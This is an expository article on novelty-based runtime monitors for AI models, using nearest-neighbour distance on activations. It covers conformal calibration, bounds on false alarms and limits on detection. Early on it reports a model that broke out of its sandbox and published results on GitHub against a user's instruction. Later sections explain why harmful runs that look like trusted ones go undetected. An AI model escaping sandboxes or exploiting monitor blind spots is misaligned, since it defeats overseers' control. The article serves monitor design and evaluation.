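# Distribution-free guarantees for runtime AI monitoring from novelty in model activations

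## What a novelty alarm on activations is

A novelty alarm on activations is a safety monitor for a neural network. It stores the network's activations, the numbers computed inside it, from runs that people have checked and trust. It compares each new run with that record and raises an alarm when the new activations are unusually far from the recorded ones. The method is attractive because it doesn't need a description of what failure looks like. That also causes most of its difficulty, because it can raise alarms on the many unusual runs that are harmless and miss some harmful runs that look normal.

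A novelty alarm is a form of runtime monitoring, which means checking a system while it is in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) places monitoring between audits before release and investigations after an incident. Monitoring matters because tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. A user had told the model to post some results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it ran in, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused access and, before restoring it, added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause the session.

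### Activations, and how to get one vector out of them

Most language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The length of the list depends on the model. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used activations of 3,584 numbers for a small Qwen model and 8,192 for a large Llama. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, describe the activations from one run as a three-dimensional array of layers, tokens and features (the numbers in each activation). With 80 layers, a thousand tokens and 8,192 features, the array holds about 655 million numbers. The monitor needs one vector from it, so someone has to choose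 a layer and a rule for selecting or combining the token activations.

There is no agreed layer from which a monitor should read activations. Naagarajan and Streif got their best results from the final layer when monitoring tool-using agents, while *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) settled on layer 31 of 80. Both choices relied on labelled examples of what the monitor was meant to detect. No such examples exist for unforeseen failures, so the builder of a monitor for them must either fix the layer in advance or tune it on known failures and hope that the choice will also work for unforeseen ones.

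The simplest way to combine activations across tokens is to keep only the last token's. In these models, each token's activation depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole text. The main alternative is to average over all tokens, but this dilutes any signal that only a few tokens carry (*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026). Taking each feature's largest value across tokens preserves such signals but makes the result sensitive to outliers.

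The evidence on which rule is better is mixed. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules for recognising 17 properties of a text, such as an academic tone. The last token scored 0.764, where 0.5 is chance, and the best rule, which pools over windows of tokens, scored 0.780. Wang and colleagues found that averaging beats any single token for text the model generates, but not for the prompt it reads. Naagarajan and Streif use the last prompt token before each of the agent's actions, because every step has such a decision point and because averaging would mix in generated text that an ordinary text monitor can read. Neither Agarwal nor Wang and colleagues measured novelty, so their rankings are only a loose guide here.

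### Why look for novelty

A straightforward way to build a monitor is to train a classifier to distinguish examples of harmful behaviour from examples of harmless behaviour. On activations, the classifier can be as simple as a learned list of weights. It multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds up the results, and treats a high total as suspicious. Classifiers like this do well on the harms in their training data but are less reliable on other harms, and nobody can label a failure that has not happened yet. Trusted runs are easier to collect because they accumulate every day that a system works.

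Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, distinguish a trained safety classifier, which tests whether an input is safe, from a novelty detector, which tests whether it resembles inputs seen before. Their classifier caught about 91% of unsafe conversations of the kind it was trained on, but only about 31% on average across seven kinds it was not trained on. A novelty detector, however, can flag harmless inputs because they are unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, adding a novelty detector made the monitor flag nearly all of them.

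In AI safety, the idea goes back to November 2022, when Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, proposed looking for novelty in a model's reasons. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might sometimes predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Checking outputs can't distinguish these cases. Christiano suggested finding the normal explanation for the prediction on trusted cases, then testing whether that explanation still applies to each new case. This method should flag an ordinary-looking input if the model treats it abnormally, but not an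 odd input that the model treats normally.

Mark Xu, who worked on the problem with Christiano, explained the idea with a factory analogy in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A factory does not know what every bad widget looks like, but it knows that the average widget is good, so it measures them all and pulls out the ones that deviate. A novelty alarm applies the same approach to a model's reasoning. Xu also made a rough argument about false alarms. If a million trusted samples come from the same distribution as later use, anything absent from all of them should be about a one-in-a-million event. That works for any single kind of reasoning, but many rare, harmless kinds can add up to frequent alarms, so a monitor builder would do better to measure the total false alarm rate on fresh trusted data.

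ARC itself raised another worry. Suppose no one tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and the AI then stops a real thief with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so the monitor may flag the defence as readily as the tampering.

Nobody yet has a general method for extracting a large model's "reasons". Distance between activations is a rough proxy that takes little compute. An activation reflects both what the text is about and how the model is processing it, and distance doesn't separate the two. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many such proxies in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found none that worked across all their models and tasks.

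### The monitor, step by step

The operator starts with two groups of trusted runs and stores one activation from each run in the first group. These activations are the reference set.

Next comes the novelty score. For a new activation $z$, compute the straight-line distance to every stored activation, sort the distances from smallest to largest, and read off the $k$-th:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

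where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored activation. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, showed that this score works well on modern image classifiers. They first rescale every activation to length one, so that only its direction counts, and used a $k$ of 50 or 200 on their smaller benchmarks. Setting $k$ above one is a precaution. With $k = 1$, a single stray point in the reference set makes everything near it look familiar.

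The second pile is the calibration set. The operator scores its runs in the same way, against the same reference set, to see how far an ordinary trusted run tends to fall from that set. They then set a threshold near the top of those scores. Any later run that scores above the threshold triggers the alarm, and a person looks at it or the system pauses.

Calibration activations are kept separate from the reference set because a stored activation is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. Scores from within the reference set would therefore be too small, and a threshold based on them would be too low. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes this split under the name inductive conformal anomaly detection and notes that it lets the operator compute all the calibration scores beforehand. Naagarajan and Streif had only 64 trusted runs in their main test, and instead left each run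 out of the reference set while scoring it.

In this toy version, an activation has two numbers instead of thousands. The five r's are reference points, the four c's are calibration points, and X is a new run.

```
 y
 5 |             X
 4 |
 3 | c
 2 |    c
 1 | r  r  r  c
 0 | r  r  c
   +----------------
     0  1  2  3  4   x
```

The new run X is at (4, 5). Its closest reference point is (2, 1), at a distance of about 4.47. The second closest is (1, 1), at a distance of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. With $k = 2$, the novelty score is the distance to the second closest point, so the score of X is 5.

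| Calibration point | Distance to second-closest reference point |
|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.00 |
| (1, 2) | 1.41 |
| (3, 1) | 2.00 |
| (0, 3) | 2.24 |

With the threshold at the largest calibration score, 2.24, X triggers the alarm. A new run at (2, 2) would score 1.41 and pass.

Other scores fit into the same procedure. Naagarajan and Streif measure how many standard deviations an activation lies from the average trusted activation, and score a whole run by its most unusual step. An average is easier to store than a reference set, but it can mislead when trusted runs form separate clumps. If half of them sit near (0, 0) and half near (10, 0), the average is (5, 0). A run that lands exactly there counts as perfectly typical, even though it is about five units from the nearest trusted run and the nearest-neighbour distance would flag it.

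### Alarm rates, and what a shuffled deck has to do with them

The false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases on which the monitor raises an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of harmful cases on which it does. Both depend on whether a case is a token, a request or a whole agent run. For example, Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% per task if a harmless task involves ten independent checks.

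Researchers often report a third number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Suppose two harmful runs score 5.00 and 1.20, and take the four calibration scores above as the benign cases. The 5.00 is higher than all four and the 1.20 is higher than one, so the harmful score is higher in 5 of the 8 pairs and the AUROC is about 0.63.

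AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks harmful cases above harmless ones across all thresholds, but a monitor in use needs a specific one. Gao tested one trained activation monitor that had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases when he set its threshold for 5% false alarms. A high AUROC is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show how many harmful cases a monitor will catch at a given false alarm rate.

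A case is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different probability distribution than the trusted examples, as the Swahili conversations did. Such a case may or may not be harmful. "Distribution-free" has two uses. Sun and colleagues apply the idea to their score, which does not assume that activations form a bell-shaped cloud or any other particular shape. In statistics, the term more often describes a guarantee that holds whatever the shape of the data. The second sense is the important one for alarms, and it does not require the first. An operator can use a score that wrongly assumes a bell shape and still set a threshold with a valid distribution-free bound on false alarms.

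Such a bound does need an assumption, usually exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new benign example would not change their joint probability. If you shuffle five cards with different numbers on them and deal four face up, the remaining card has a one in five chance of being the highest, whatever the numbers are. In the same way, the score of a new benign run in the toy example has a one in five chance of exceeding all four calibration scores, so a threshold at the highest calibration score gives a false-alarm rate of 20%. That is far too high for most uses, but more calibration runs lower it, and with 99 of them the same rule gives 1%.

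The argument works as long as the deck is shuffled, even though the cards aren't independent. If the highest card is already on the table, for example, the hidden card can't be the highest. The argument fails if the dealer slips high cards to the bottom of the deck, or if what users ask for changes after the calibration runs are collected.

The card argument works for any score, good or bad. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) bounds false alarms for a robot monitor in a similar way, using successful runs for calibration and a trained failure detector for the score. A monitor could even ignore the activations and use a random number as its score. With 99 calibration runs, it would still raise false alarms on 1% of benign runs, as guaranteed, but it would also catch only 1% of harmful runs.

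A trustworthy novelty alarm needs an upper bound on its false-alarm rate and a lower bound on its detection rate. An operator can get the first from trusted runs, provided that future benign runs resemble them in the way the shuffle requires. Trusted runs alone are not enough for the second, because the detection rate depends on where the activations of harmful runs fall. A harmful run whose activation lands among the reference points gets a low score, however carefully the operator chose the threshold.

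## How calibration bounds the false-alarm rate

The toy monitor put its threshold at the largest of four calibration scores and accepted the false-alarm rate that came with it. An operator would rather pick the rate first and then find the threshold. The standard tool for this is the conformal p-value, which replaces a novelty score with its rank among the calibration scores. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the calibration scores and $s$ is the score of a new run, then

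$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration scores that are at least as large as the new one. A small p-value means that few trusted runs were as unusual as this one. In the toy example, X scored higher than all four calibration runs, so its p-value is 1/5. The run at (2, 2) scored 1.41, which three calibration scores match or exceed, so its p-value is 4/5.

The operator chooses a target rate $\alpha$, such as 1%, and raises an alarm whenever $p \le \alpha$. The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator of the p-value stands for the new run itself. Without it, X would have a p-value of zero and trigger an alarm at any target rate, even one in a billion, based on only four trusted runs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents a software package that adds this alarm rule to existing anomaly detectors.

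### The proof

If the calibration runs and a new benign run are exchangeable, then $P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$. The proof is the card argument with ties allowed.

Adding the new run's score to the $n$ calibration scores gives $n+1$ scores. Let $R_i$ be the number of these scores, including the $i$-th itself, that are at least as large as the $i$-th. The new run's p-value is $R_{n+1}/(n+1)$. The alarm goes off exactly when $R_{n+1} \le m$, where $m$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down.

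At most $m$ of the $n+1$ runs can have $R_i \le m$. All the runs that do score at least as high as the lowest-scoring one among them, so that run's $R_i$ counts them all. Since its $R_i$ is at most $m$, there are at most $m$ such runs.

By exchangeability, all $n+1$ runs, including the new one, have the same chance of belonging to the group. These chances add up to the group's expected size, which is at most $m$, so each is at most $m/(n+1)$, and therefore at most $\alpha$. This completes the proof. Without ties the chance is exactly $m/(n+1)$, and ties can only lower it.

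Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, derive the same fact about ranks and stress that such results are "finite-sample", meaning that they hold for any number of calibration runs, not just in the limit of large samples.

Like the card argument, the proof holds for bad scores, even one that ranks values in the wrong direction. In an example from *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), nine ordinary values are below a tenth value of 3.80. Ranking from the bottom gives the tenth value a p-value of 1, and ranking from the top gives it 1/10. Both p-values are valid, but only the second can flag unusually large values.

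### Keeping the calibration runs out of the design

The proof requires the operator to treat all $n+1$ runs alike. This is the more fundamental reason to keep the reference set separate from the calibration set. If the same runs served as both, each calibration run would have itself as a neighbour, but the new run would not. With $k = 1$, the monitor would then raise an alarm on almost every new run.

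With the $k$-th nearest-neighbour distance as the score, the operator can use the same trusted runs as both reference and calibration data without breaking the bound. The operator scores each trusted run against all the other trusted runs, and the new run against all of them. If each trusted run could also count the new run as a neighbour, the scoring would be symmetric and the rank proof would apply. Adding a neighbour cannot increase the $k$-th distance, so the operator's calibration scores are at least as large as in the symmetric version. The p-value is then at least as large too, so false alarms are no more frequent.

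This doesn't work for every score. Naagarajan and Streif also left out one run at a time, but they measured distance from an average, and an extra run can move an average in either direction. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that guarantees vary among methods that reuse data and do not match the exact guarantee of a clean split.

A subtler mistake is to use the calibration runs to choose $k$ or the layer. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and the novelty scores from each are independent noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration runs, setting the threshold at the largest calibration score gives an average false-alarm rate of 1% at any one layer. If the operator picks the layer with the lowest threshold, hoping to catch more, that threshold is low only by luck. The false-alarm rate at the chosen layer rises to about 5% on average, while detection is still no better than chance.

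Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, explain that the operator's choice makes the calibration runs and the new run no longer exchangeable, because it depends on the calibration runs but not on the new one. For independent data, they also quote a bound on how much this can raise the false-alarm rate. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration runs. With 80 candidates and 999 calibration runs, it is about six percentage points, so a nominal 1% rate could be as high as 7%. This is a worst case, but the bound is too loose to be much use to an operator who wants a guarantee at 1%.

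The simplest remedy is a third group of trusted runs. The operator tests layers and values of $k$ on that group and any known failures, then fixes the choice before computing the calibration scores. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) describes this extra split as essential for validity and says it usually reduces detection only slightly when data are plentiful. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) similarly requires the selection rule to be independent of the calibration data, given the new example. When data are scarce, Liang and colleagues include the new example in the selection as well, which restores the symmetry without the extra split but requires repeating the selection for each new example.

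### One calibration set, used many times

When $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a p-value of at most $\alpha$ requires $1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\} \le 10$, so at most nine calibration scores can match or exceed the new one. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when the new score is above the 10th largest calibration score.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. The operator collects only one, and its 10th largest score may happen to be rather low or rather high. If the scores are independent and continuous, the spread of the resulting false-alarm rate follows a known law. Replace each calibration score by the share of benign runs that would score higher. These shares behave like 999 independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the false-alarm rate at the threshold is the 10th smallest of them. The 10th smallest of 999 such numbers follows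 the Beta(10, 990) distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are

$$\frac{10}{1000} = 1\%, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{10 \times 990}{1000^2 \times 1001}} \approx 0.31\%.$$

The middle 90% of this distribution runs from about 0.54% to 1.57%. About 46% of calibration sets give a false-alarm rate above the 1% target, and about 7% give a rate above 1.5%.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use this law to distinguish two kinds of guarantee. The rank proof gives a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets and new examples. They point out that such a system works on average for different researchers with different data, which is little comfort to one researcher with one data set. Similarly, an operator who calibrates a monitor once and then screens requests for a year applies the same threshold to every request, so the effect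 of an unlucky calibration set does not average out.

More calibration data narrows the spread, but slowly. The standard deviation as a fraction of the target is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, or about 32% in the example. Reducing it to 10% takes about 10,000 calibration runs for a 1% target and about 100,000 for a 0.1% target.

A calibration-conditional guarantee holds, with a stated confidence, for the one calibration set the operator has, but it requires a higher threshold. With 999 calibration runs, moving the threshold from the 10th largest score to the 5th largest cuts the chance of a false-alarm rate above 1% from 46% to about 3%. With the 6th largest, that chance is nearly 7%, so an operator who wants 95% confidence has to use the 5th. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.5%, but the monitor then misses any harmful run that scores between the 10th largest score and the 5th.

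That calculation covers one threshold fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues also construct p-values that hold for all thresholds at once, so the operator can choose a threshold after seeing the scores. Their adjustment adds the least to small p-values, which are the ones that trigger alarms. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, it raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046 and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. A standard confidence band of constant width would add almost 0.04 to each, so no run could trigger an alarm at a 1% target.

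### The smallest useful calibration set

The highest finite threshold that the ranks offer is the largest calibration score. Even this can be too low. The false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ if all the calibration scores happen to miss the top $\alpha$ share of benign scores. For $m$ independent benign units this has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that below a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, the operator needs

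$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1 - \alpha)}.$$

Gao applies this formula to activation monitors. The table uses $\delta = 5\%$ and also lists the smaller number of calibration samples, $1/\alpha - 1$, that suffices for the marginal guarantee.

| Target false-alarm rate | Benign units for the marginal guarantee | Independent benign units for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
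| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The 64 trusted runs in Naagarajan and Streif's main test would barely support a 5% target with 95% confidence, even if all of them went into calibration. In a test on web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent benign units for calibration, too few to certify any false-alarm rate below about 12%. His rule was to set no threshold in that case, so the monitor raised no alarms, and he declined to count its false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

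Gao points out that the high-confidence bound needs independent units, while exchangeability is enough for the marginal bound. The hundred activations from a hundred-step agent run share a task and much of their text, so they count as one unit. For a bound per run, the operator can reduce each calibration run to its highest step score and do the same with each new run.

Both guarantees also average over kinds of request. If a tenth of benign requests are in Swahili and all the false alarms fall on them, a 1% overall rate means a 10% rate for requests in Swahili. Gao saw a similar pattern on a small scale. A text-based monitor he used for comparison raised two false alarms on 75 benign cases, both among the 14 that involved Slack.

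### A million requests a day

People who review alarms want to know how many are real, and the false-alarm rate alone doesn't measure that. For example, if a service handles a million requests a day, ten of them harmful, a monitor that has a 1% false-alarm rate and catches half of the harmful requests will raise about 10,000 false alarms and five real ones each day.

| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
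| Harmful | 10 | 5 |
| Benign | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

About one alarm in 2,000 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes more than 800 hours a day, and the monitor still misses five of the ten harmful requests. Better detection hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all ten would still raise the same 10,000 false alarms.

Half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about five in a million without any loss of detection. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes about 600,000 independent benign units, and calibration does not ensure that the monitor would still catch five harmful requests at the higher threshold. A more realistic use is as a first filter that takes little compute and passes 1% of the traffic to a slower, better check.

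The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, where the share counts as zero if there are no alarms. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is applied to a batch of requests. It sorts the $m$ p-values in the batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ requests with the smallest p-values. Here $\alpha$ is the maximum tolerated false discovery rate. The cutoff for p-values is very low when few requests stand out and rises as more do.

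Conformal p-values are dependent because they all share one calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every p-value in the batch comes out too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this dependence, on average over calibration sets. The dependence does invalidate some other methods, such as Fisher's test, which multiplies the p-values in a batch to judge whether the batch contains any anomaly. With a nominal error rate of 5% and a batch three times the size of a large calibration set, Fisher's test raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time. An operator who pools weak evidence across many requests in this way therefore needs calibration-conditional p-values or a corrected test.

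Bates and colleagues also measured how much the stronger guarantee reduces detection. They ran a standard anomaly detector on seven data sets with a target false discovery rate of 20%. On credit card fraud, the detector caught 68% of the frauds using marginal p-values, with a false discovery rate that averaged 19% and was about 23% at the 90th percentile of repetitions. Calibration-conditional p-values lowered the 90th-percentile rate to 20%, but detection fell to 61%. On mammography data, detection fell from 18% to 6%. These test conditions were favorable because one example in ten was an anomaly, whereas in the imagined service one request in 100,000 is harmful.

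At such low rates, the main obstacle is that with $n$ calibration runs, no conformal p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, however extreme the run. With 999 calibration runs, a run that scores just above the largest calibration score and one that exceeds it by a thousand times as much both get a p-value of 0.001. Deng and Fu (2026) show in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that Benjamini–Hochberg, applied to $m$ requests with a target of $\alpha$, therefore flags nothing unless it can flag at least $m/((n+1)\alpha)$ requests together. For a million requests, 999 calibration runs and a target of 10%, that minimum is 10,000 requests, so if only ten were harmful, the procedure would almost always flag none.

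The remedy is a much larger calibration set. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, found that the procedure performs nearly as well as it would with full knowledge of the benign distribution once $n$ is around $m/(\alpha k)$, where $k$ is the number of anomalies that stand out clearly. If five harmful requests stand out among a million and the target is 10%, this comes to two million calibration runs. That may be feasible for a large service with an easy way to establish that the runs were benign. Mary and Roquain applied the procedure to a search for faint galaxies, with about 3.3 million test points and as many calibration points.

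The operator can also remove the floor by replacing a p-value of 0.001 with a random number between 0 and 0.001. Deng and Fu prove that this keeps the p-values valid and preserves false discovery control, provided each run gets its own independent draw. The guarantee fails if the operator assigns the smallest draws to the runs with the highest scores. Randomising can produce alarms where the ordinary p-values allow none, but it adds no information about the benign tail. A harmful run that scores far above the largest calibration score and a benign run that scores just above it are equally likely to draw the smaller number. Deng and Fu conclude that randomising is generally no substitute for more calibration data.

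### What the bound leaves out

The example assumed a 50% detection rate, which calibration on benign runs can't guarantee. Calibration can, however, support an upper limit on the detection rate. That limit depends on how much the activations of harmful runs overlap with those of benign ones.

Let $P$ be the distribution of benign activations and $Q$ any other distribution. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event, the definition used in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024):

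$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Once the operator has fixed the reference set and the threshold, there is some region $A$ of activations on which the monitor raises an alarm. By the definition, $Q(A) \le P(A) + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$. This holds for whatever region the calibration set produces, so it also holds on average over independently drawn calibration sets. The rank proof bounds the average of $P(A)$ by $\alpha$, and therefore

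$$P(\text{alarm under } Q) \le \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a similar short proof for prediction sets, the more common use of conformal methods.

Let $Q$ be the distribution of activations from some kind of harmful run. If its total variation distance from the benign distribution is 0.10 and the target false-alarm rate is 1%, the monitor catches at most 11% of these runs on average. Changing $k$ or the distance measure can't raise this limit, because the proof holds for any region $A$. A different layer may help if harmful and benign runs differ more there. But an activation is a fixed function of the model's input, as Gao notes, so no layer can separate two kinds of run better than an ideal observer of the same input could. Real observers are far from ideal, so activations may still be useful.

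When the total variation distance is zero, no test with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ can detect more than a share $\alpha$ of the harmful cases. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) states this result and shows that the converse fails, because a large distance does not make detection possible if the tester doesn't know which harmful distribution to test for. Suppose benign runs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, while harmful runs spread evenly over either the left half or the right half, and nobody knows which. Either harmful distribution is at a distance of 0.5 from the benign one, so the inequality would allow a detection rate of 51% at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the benign distribution is an equal mixture of the two possible harmful distributions, so the false-alarm rate is the average of the two detection rates. At a 1% false-alarm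 rate, a monitor could therefore detect 2% of harmful runs in one half and none in the other, or 1% in each, but the two rates must add up to 2%.

A novelty monitor faces much the same problem with unforeseen failures. It relies on the assumption that harmful runs lie far from the trusted ones, which improves detection of distant harmful runs but weakens detection of nearby ones. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (2024) likewise concludes that no test does well when the new distribution is too close to the old one.

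The same inequality limits the increase in false alarms when $Q$ is benign traffic that has drifted a little. Suppose a product update leads to a new kind of harmless request that makes up 2% of the traffic. The total variation distance between old and new benign traffic is then at most 0.02, so a monitor calibrated to 1% has a false-alarm rate of at most 3%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a more general bound of this kind for data that need not be exchangeable. These bounds add a fixed amount to the target, so they are weak for strict targets. At a target of 0.1%, the same 2% of new requests could raise the rate to 2.1%, 21 times the target. Larger shifts have made calibrated thresholds unreliable in practice, but operators can reweight or update the calibration as traffic changes.

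Total variation is hard to estimate from samples, especially in thousands of dimensions. Because the monitor reduces each activation to one score and compares it with a threshold, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the scores of benign runs and those of other runs can replace total variation in the inequality. This distance is the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the shares of the two groups that score above the threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses it for prediction sets and notes that it is often much smaller than total variation, which makes the bound tighter. An operator can estimate it for benign drift from a fresh batch of trusted scores.

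For harmful runs, the tighter bound also gives a lower maximum detection rate. Harmful activations might occupy a region that no benign run enters, so that their total variation distance from benign activations is 1. But if they are about as far from their nearest reference points as benign activations usually are, the two sets of scores will be similar, and the monitor will flag harmful runs no more often than benign ones.

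## What nearest-neighbour distance measures in thousands of dimensions

A poor choice of distance, like any other bad score, doesn't break the false-alarm bound, but it makes the monitor detect fewer harmful runs. A harmful run triggers an alarm only if it lies farther from the reference set than nearly all benign runs. Harmful runs can be harder to pick out in thousands of dimensions than in two, because most pairs of points can be about equally far apart.

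### When all distances look alike

The squared straight-line distance between two activations is the sum of their squared differences in each coordinate. If many coordinates contribute about equally and vary more or less independently, their fluctuations largely cancel out and the total is nearly the same for every pair, an effect called distance concentration.

The best-known theorem about it comes from Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* They consider a fixed number of stored points and a query point that is independent of them. Let $D_d$ be the distance from the query to a random stored point in $d$ dimensions. If

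$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{D_d}{\mathbb{E}[D_d]}\right) \to 0 \quad \text{as } d \to \infty,$$

then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that the farthest stored point is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times as far away as the nearest one tends to 1. The coordinates need not be independent. In one of their examples, every coordinate correlates with every other and the condition still holds. They also simulated a million evenly spread points. In one dimension the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it was only about four times as far.

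The conditions do not cover some important cases. A query that nearly copies a stored point has a close neighbour in any number of dimensions. The variance condition can also fail when the points form tight clusters and the query lands in one, or when the points lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the larger space. When Beyer and colleagues placed their points on a plane, distances behaved as they do in two dimensions, even though each point had 100 coordinates.

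A different distance might preserve more contrast. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, compared the family

$$\lVert x - y \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $p = 2$ gives the straight-line distance. Their measure was relative contrast, the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest. For uniform data it falls like $1/\sqrt{d}$ whatever the value of $p$, but it is also proportional to $\sqrt{1/(2p+1)}$, so a smaller $p$ keeps more contrast. They therefore favoured $p = 1$ over $p = 2$, and fractions below 1 over both.

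That advice depends on the data being uniform. In *The Concentration of Fractional Distances*, François, Wertz and Verleysen (2007) found more contrast at higher $p$ than at fractional $p$ on a breast cancer dataset. In *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) proved that for broad classes of distributions with independent coordinates, concentration is exponentially fast in $d$, at a rate that no choice of $p$ can push down to zero. Their proof assumes that coordinates do not fall near zero too often, and a small $p$ does help for some distributions that violate this assumption.

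A monitor compares one run's neighbour distance with those of other runs. Relative contrast doesn't quite measure this, because it compares the distances from one query to many stored points. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives an example in which relative contrast vanishes as the dimension grows, but a noisy point's nearest neighbour is still very probably its true neighbour.

Neighbour distances concentrate too. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) describes 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube. The median distance from a random query to its nearest neighbour is 1.97, and the average distance between two points is 2.87. Detection depends on how large an increase in the score is compared with the spread of benign scores, so a narrow spread is not bad in itself and makes a small increase easier to notice.

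### One shifted coordinate among thousands

A simple model makes the comparison exact. Let every coordinate of a benign activation be an independent standard normal number, which means that it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference between two such numbers has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Over $d$ coordinates, the squared distance between two activations has mean $2d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8d}$. Taking the square root gives a distance of about $\sqrt{2d}$, with a standard deviation of about

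$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2\sqrt{2d}} = 1.$$

The typical distance grows with $d$, while the spread of distances stays near 1. At $d = 10$, the typical distance is about 4.5 and the relative spread is about 22%. At $d = 4{,}096$, a realistic size for a language model, the typical distance is about 90.5 and the relative spread is about 1%.

Now suppose that harmful runs differ from benign ones in a single coordinate, which is higher by $s$. The expected squared distance between a harmful run and a benign one is then $2d + s^2$. A shift of $s = 5$ is very large for that coordinate, at five standard deviations. But with $d = 4{,}096$, it raises the expected squared distance only from 8,192 to 8,217, and the standard deviation of the squared distance is about 181.

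A monitor uses many reference points rather than one, but this doesn't help much. The benign cloud is the same in every direction, so the probability of an alarm, averaged over reference sets, depends only on the new activation's distance from the centre. The best possible monitor of this kind would measure that distance exactly. The table compares this ideal monitor with a test of the shifted coordinate alone, with $s = 5$ and a false-alarm rate of 1% for both.

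| Dimensions | Typical distance | Relative spread | Detection by distance, at best | Detection by the shifted coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 22% | 87% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 7% | 26% | 99.6% |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 1% | 2% | 99.6% |

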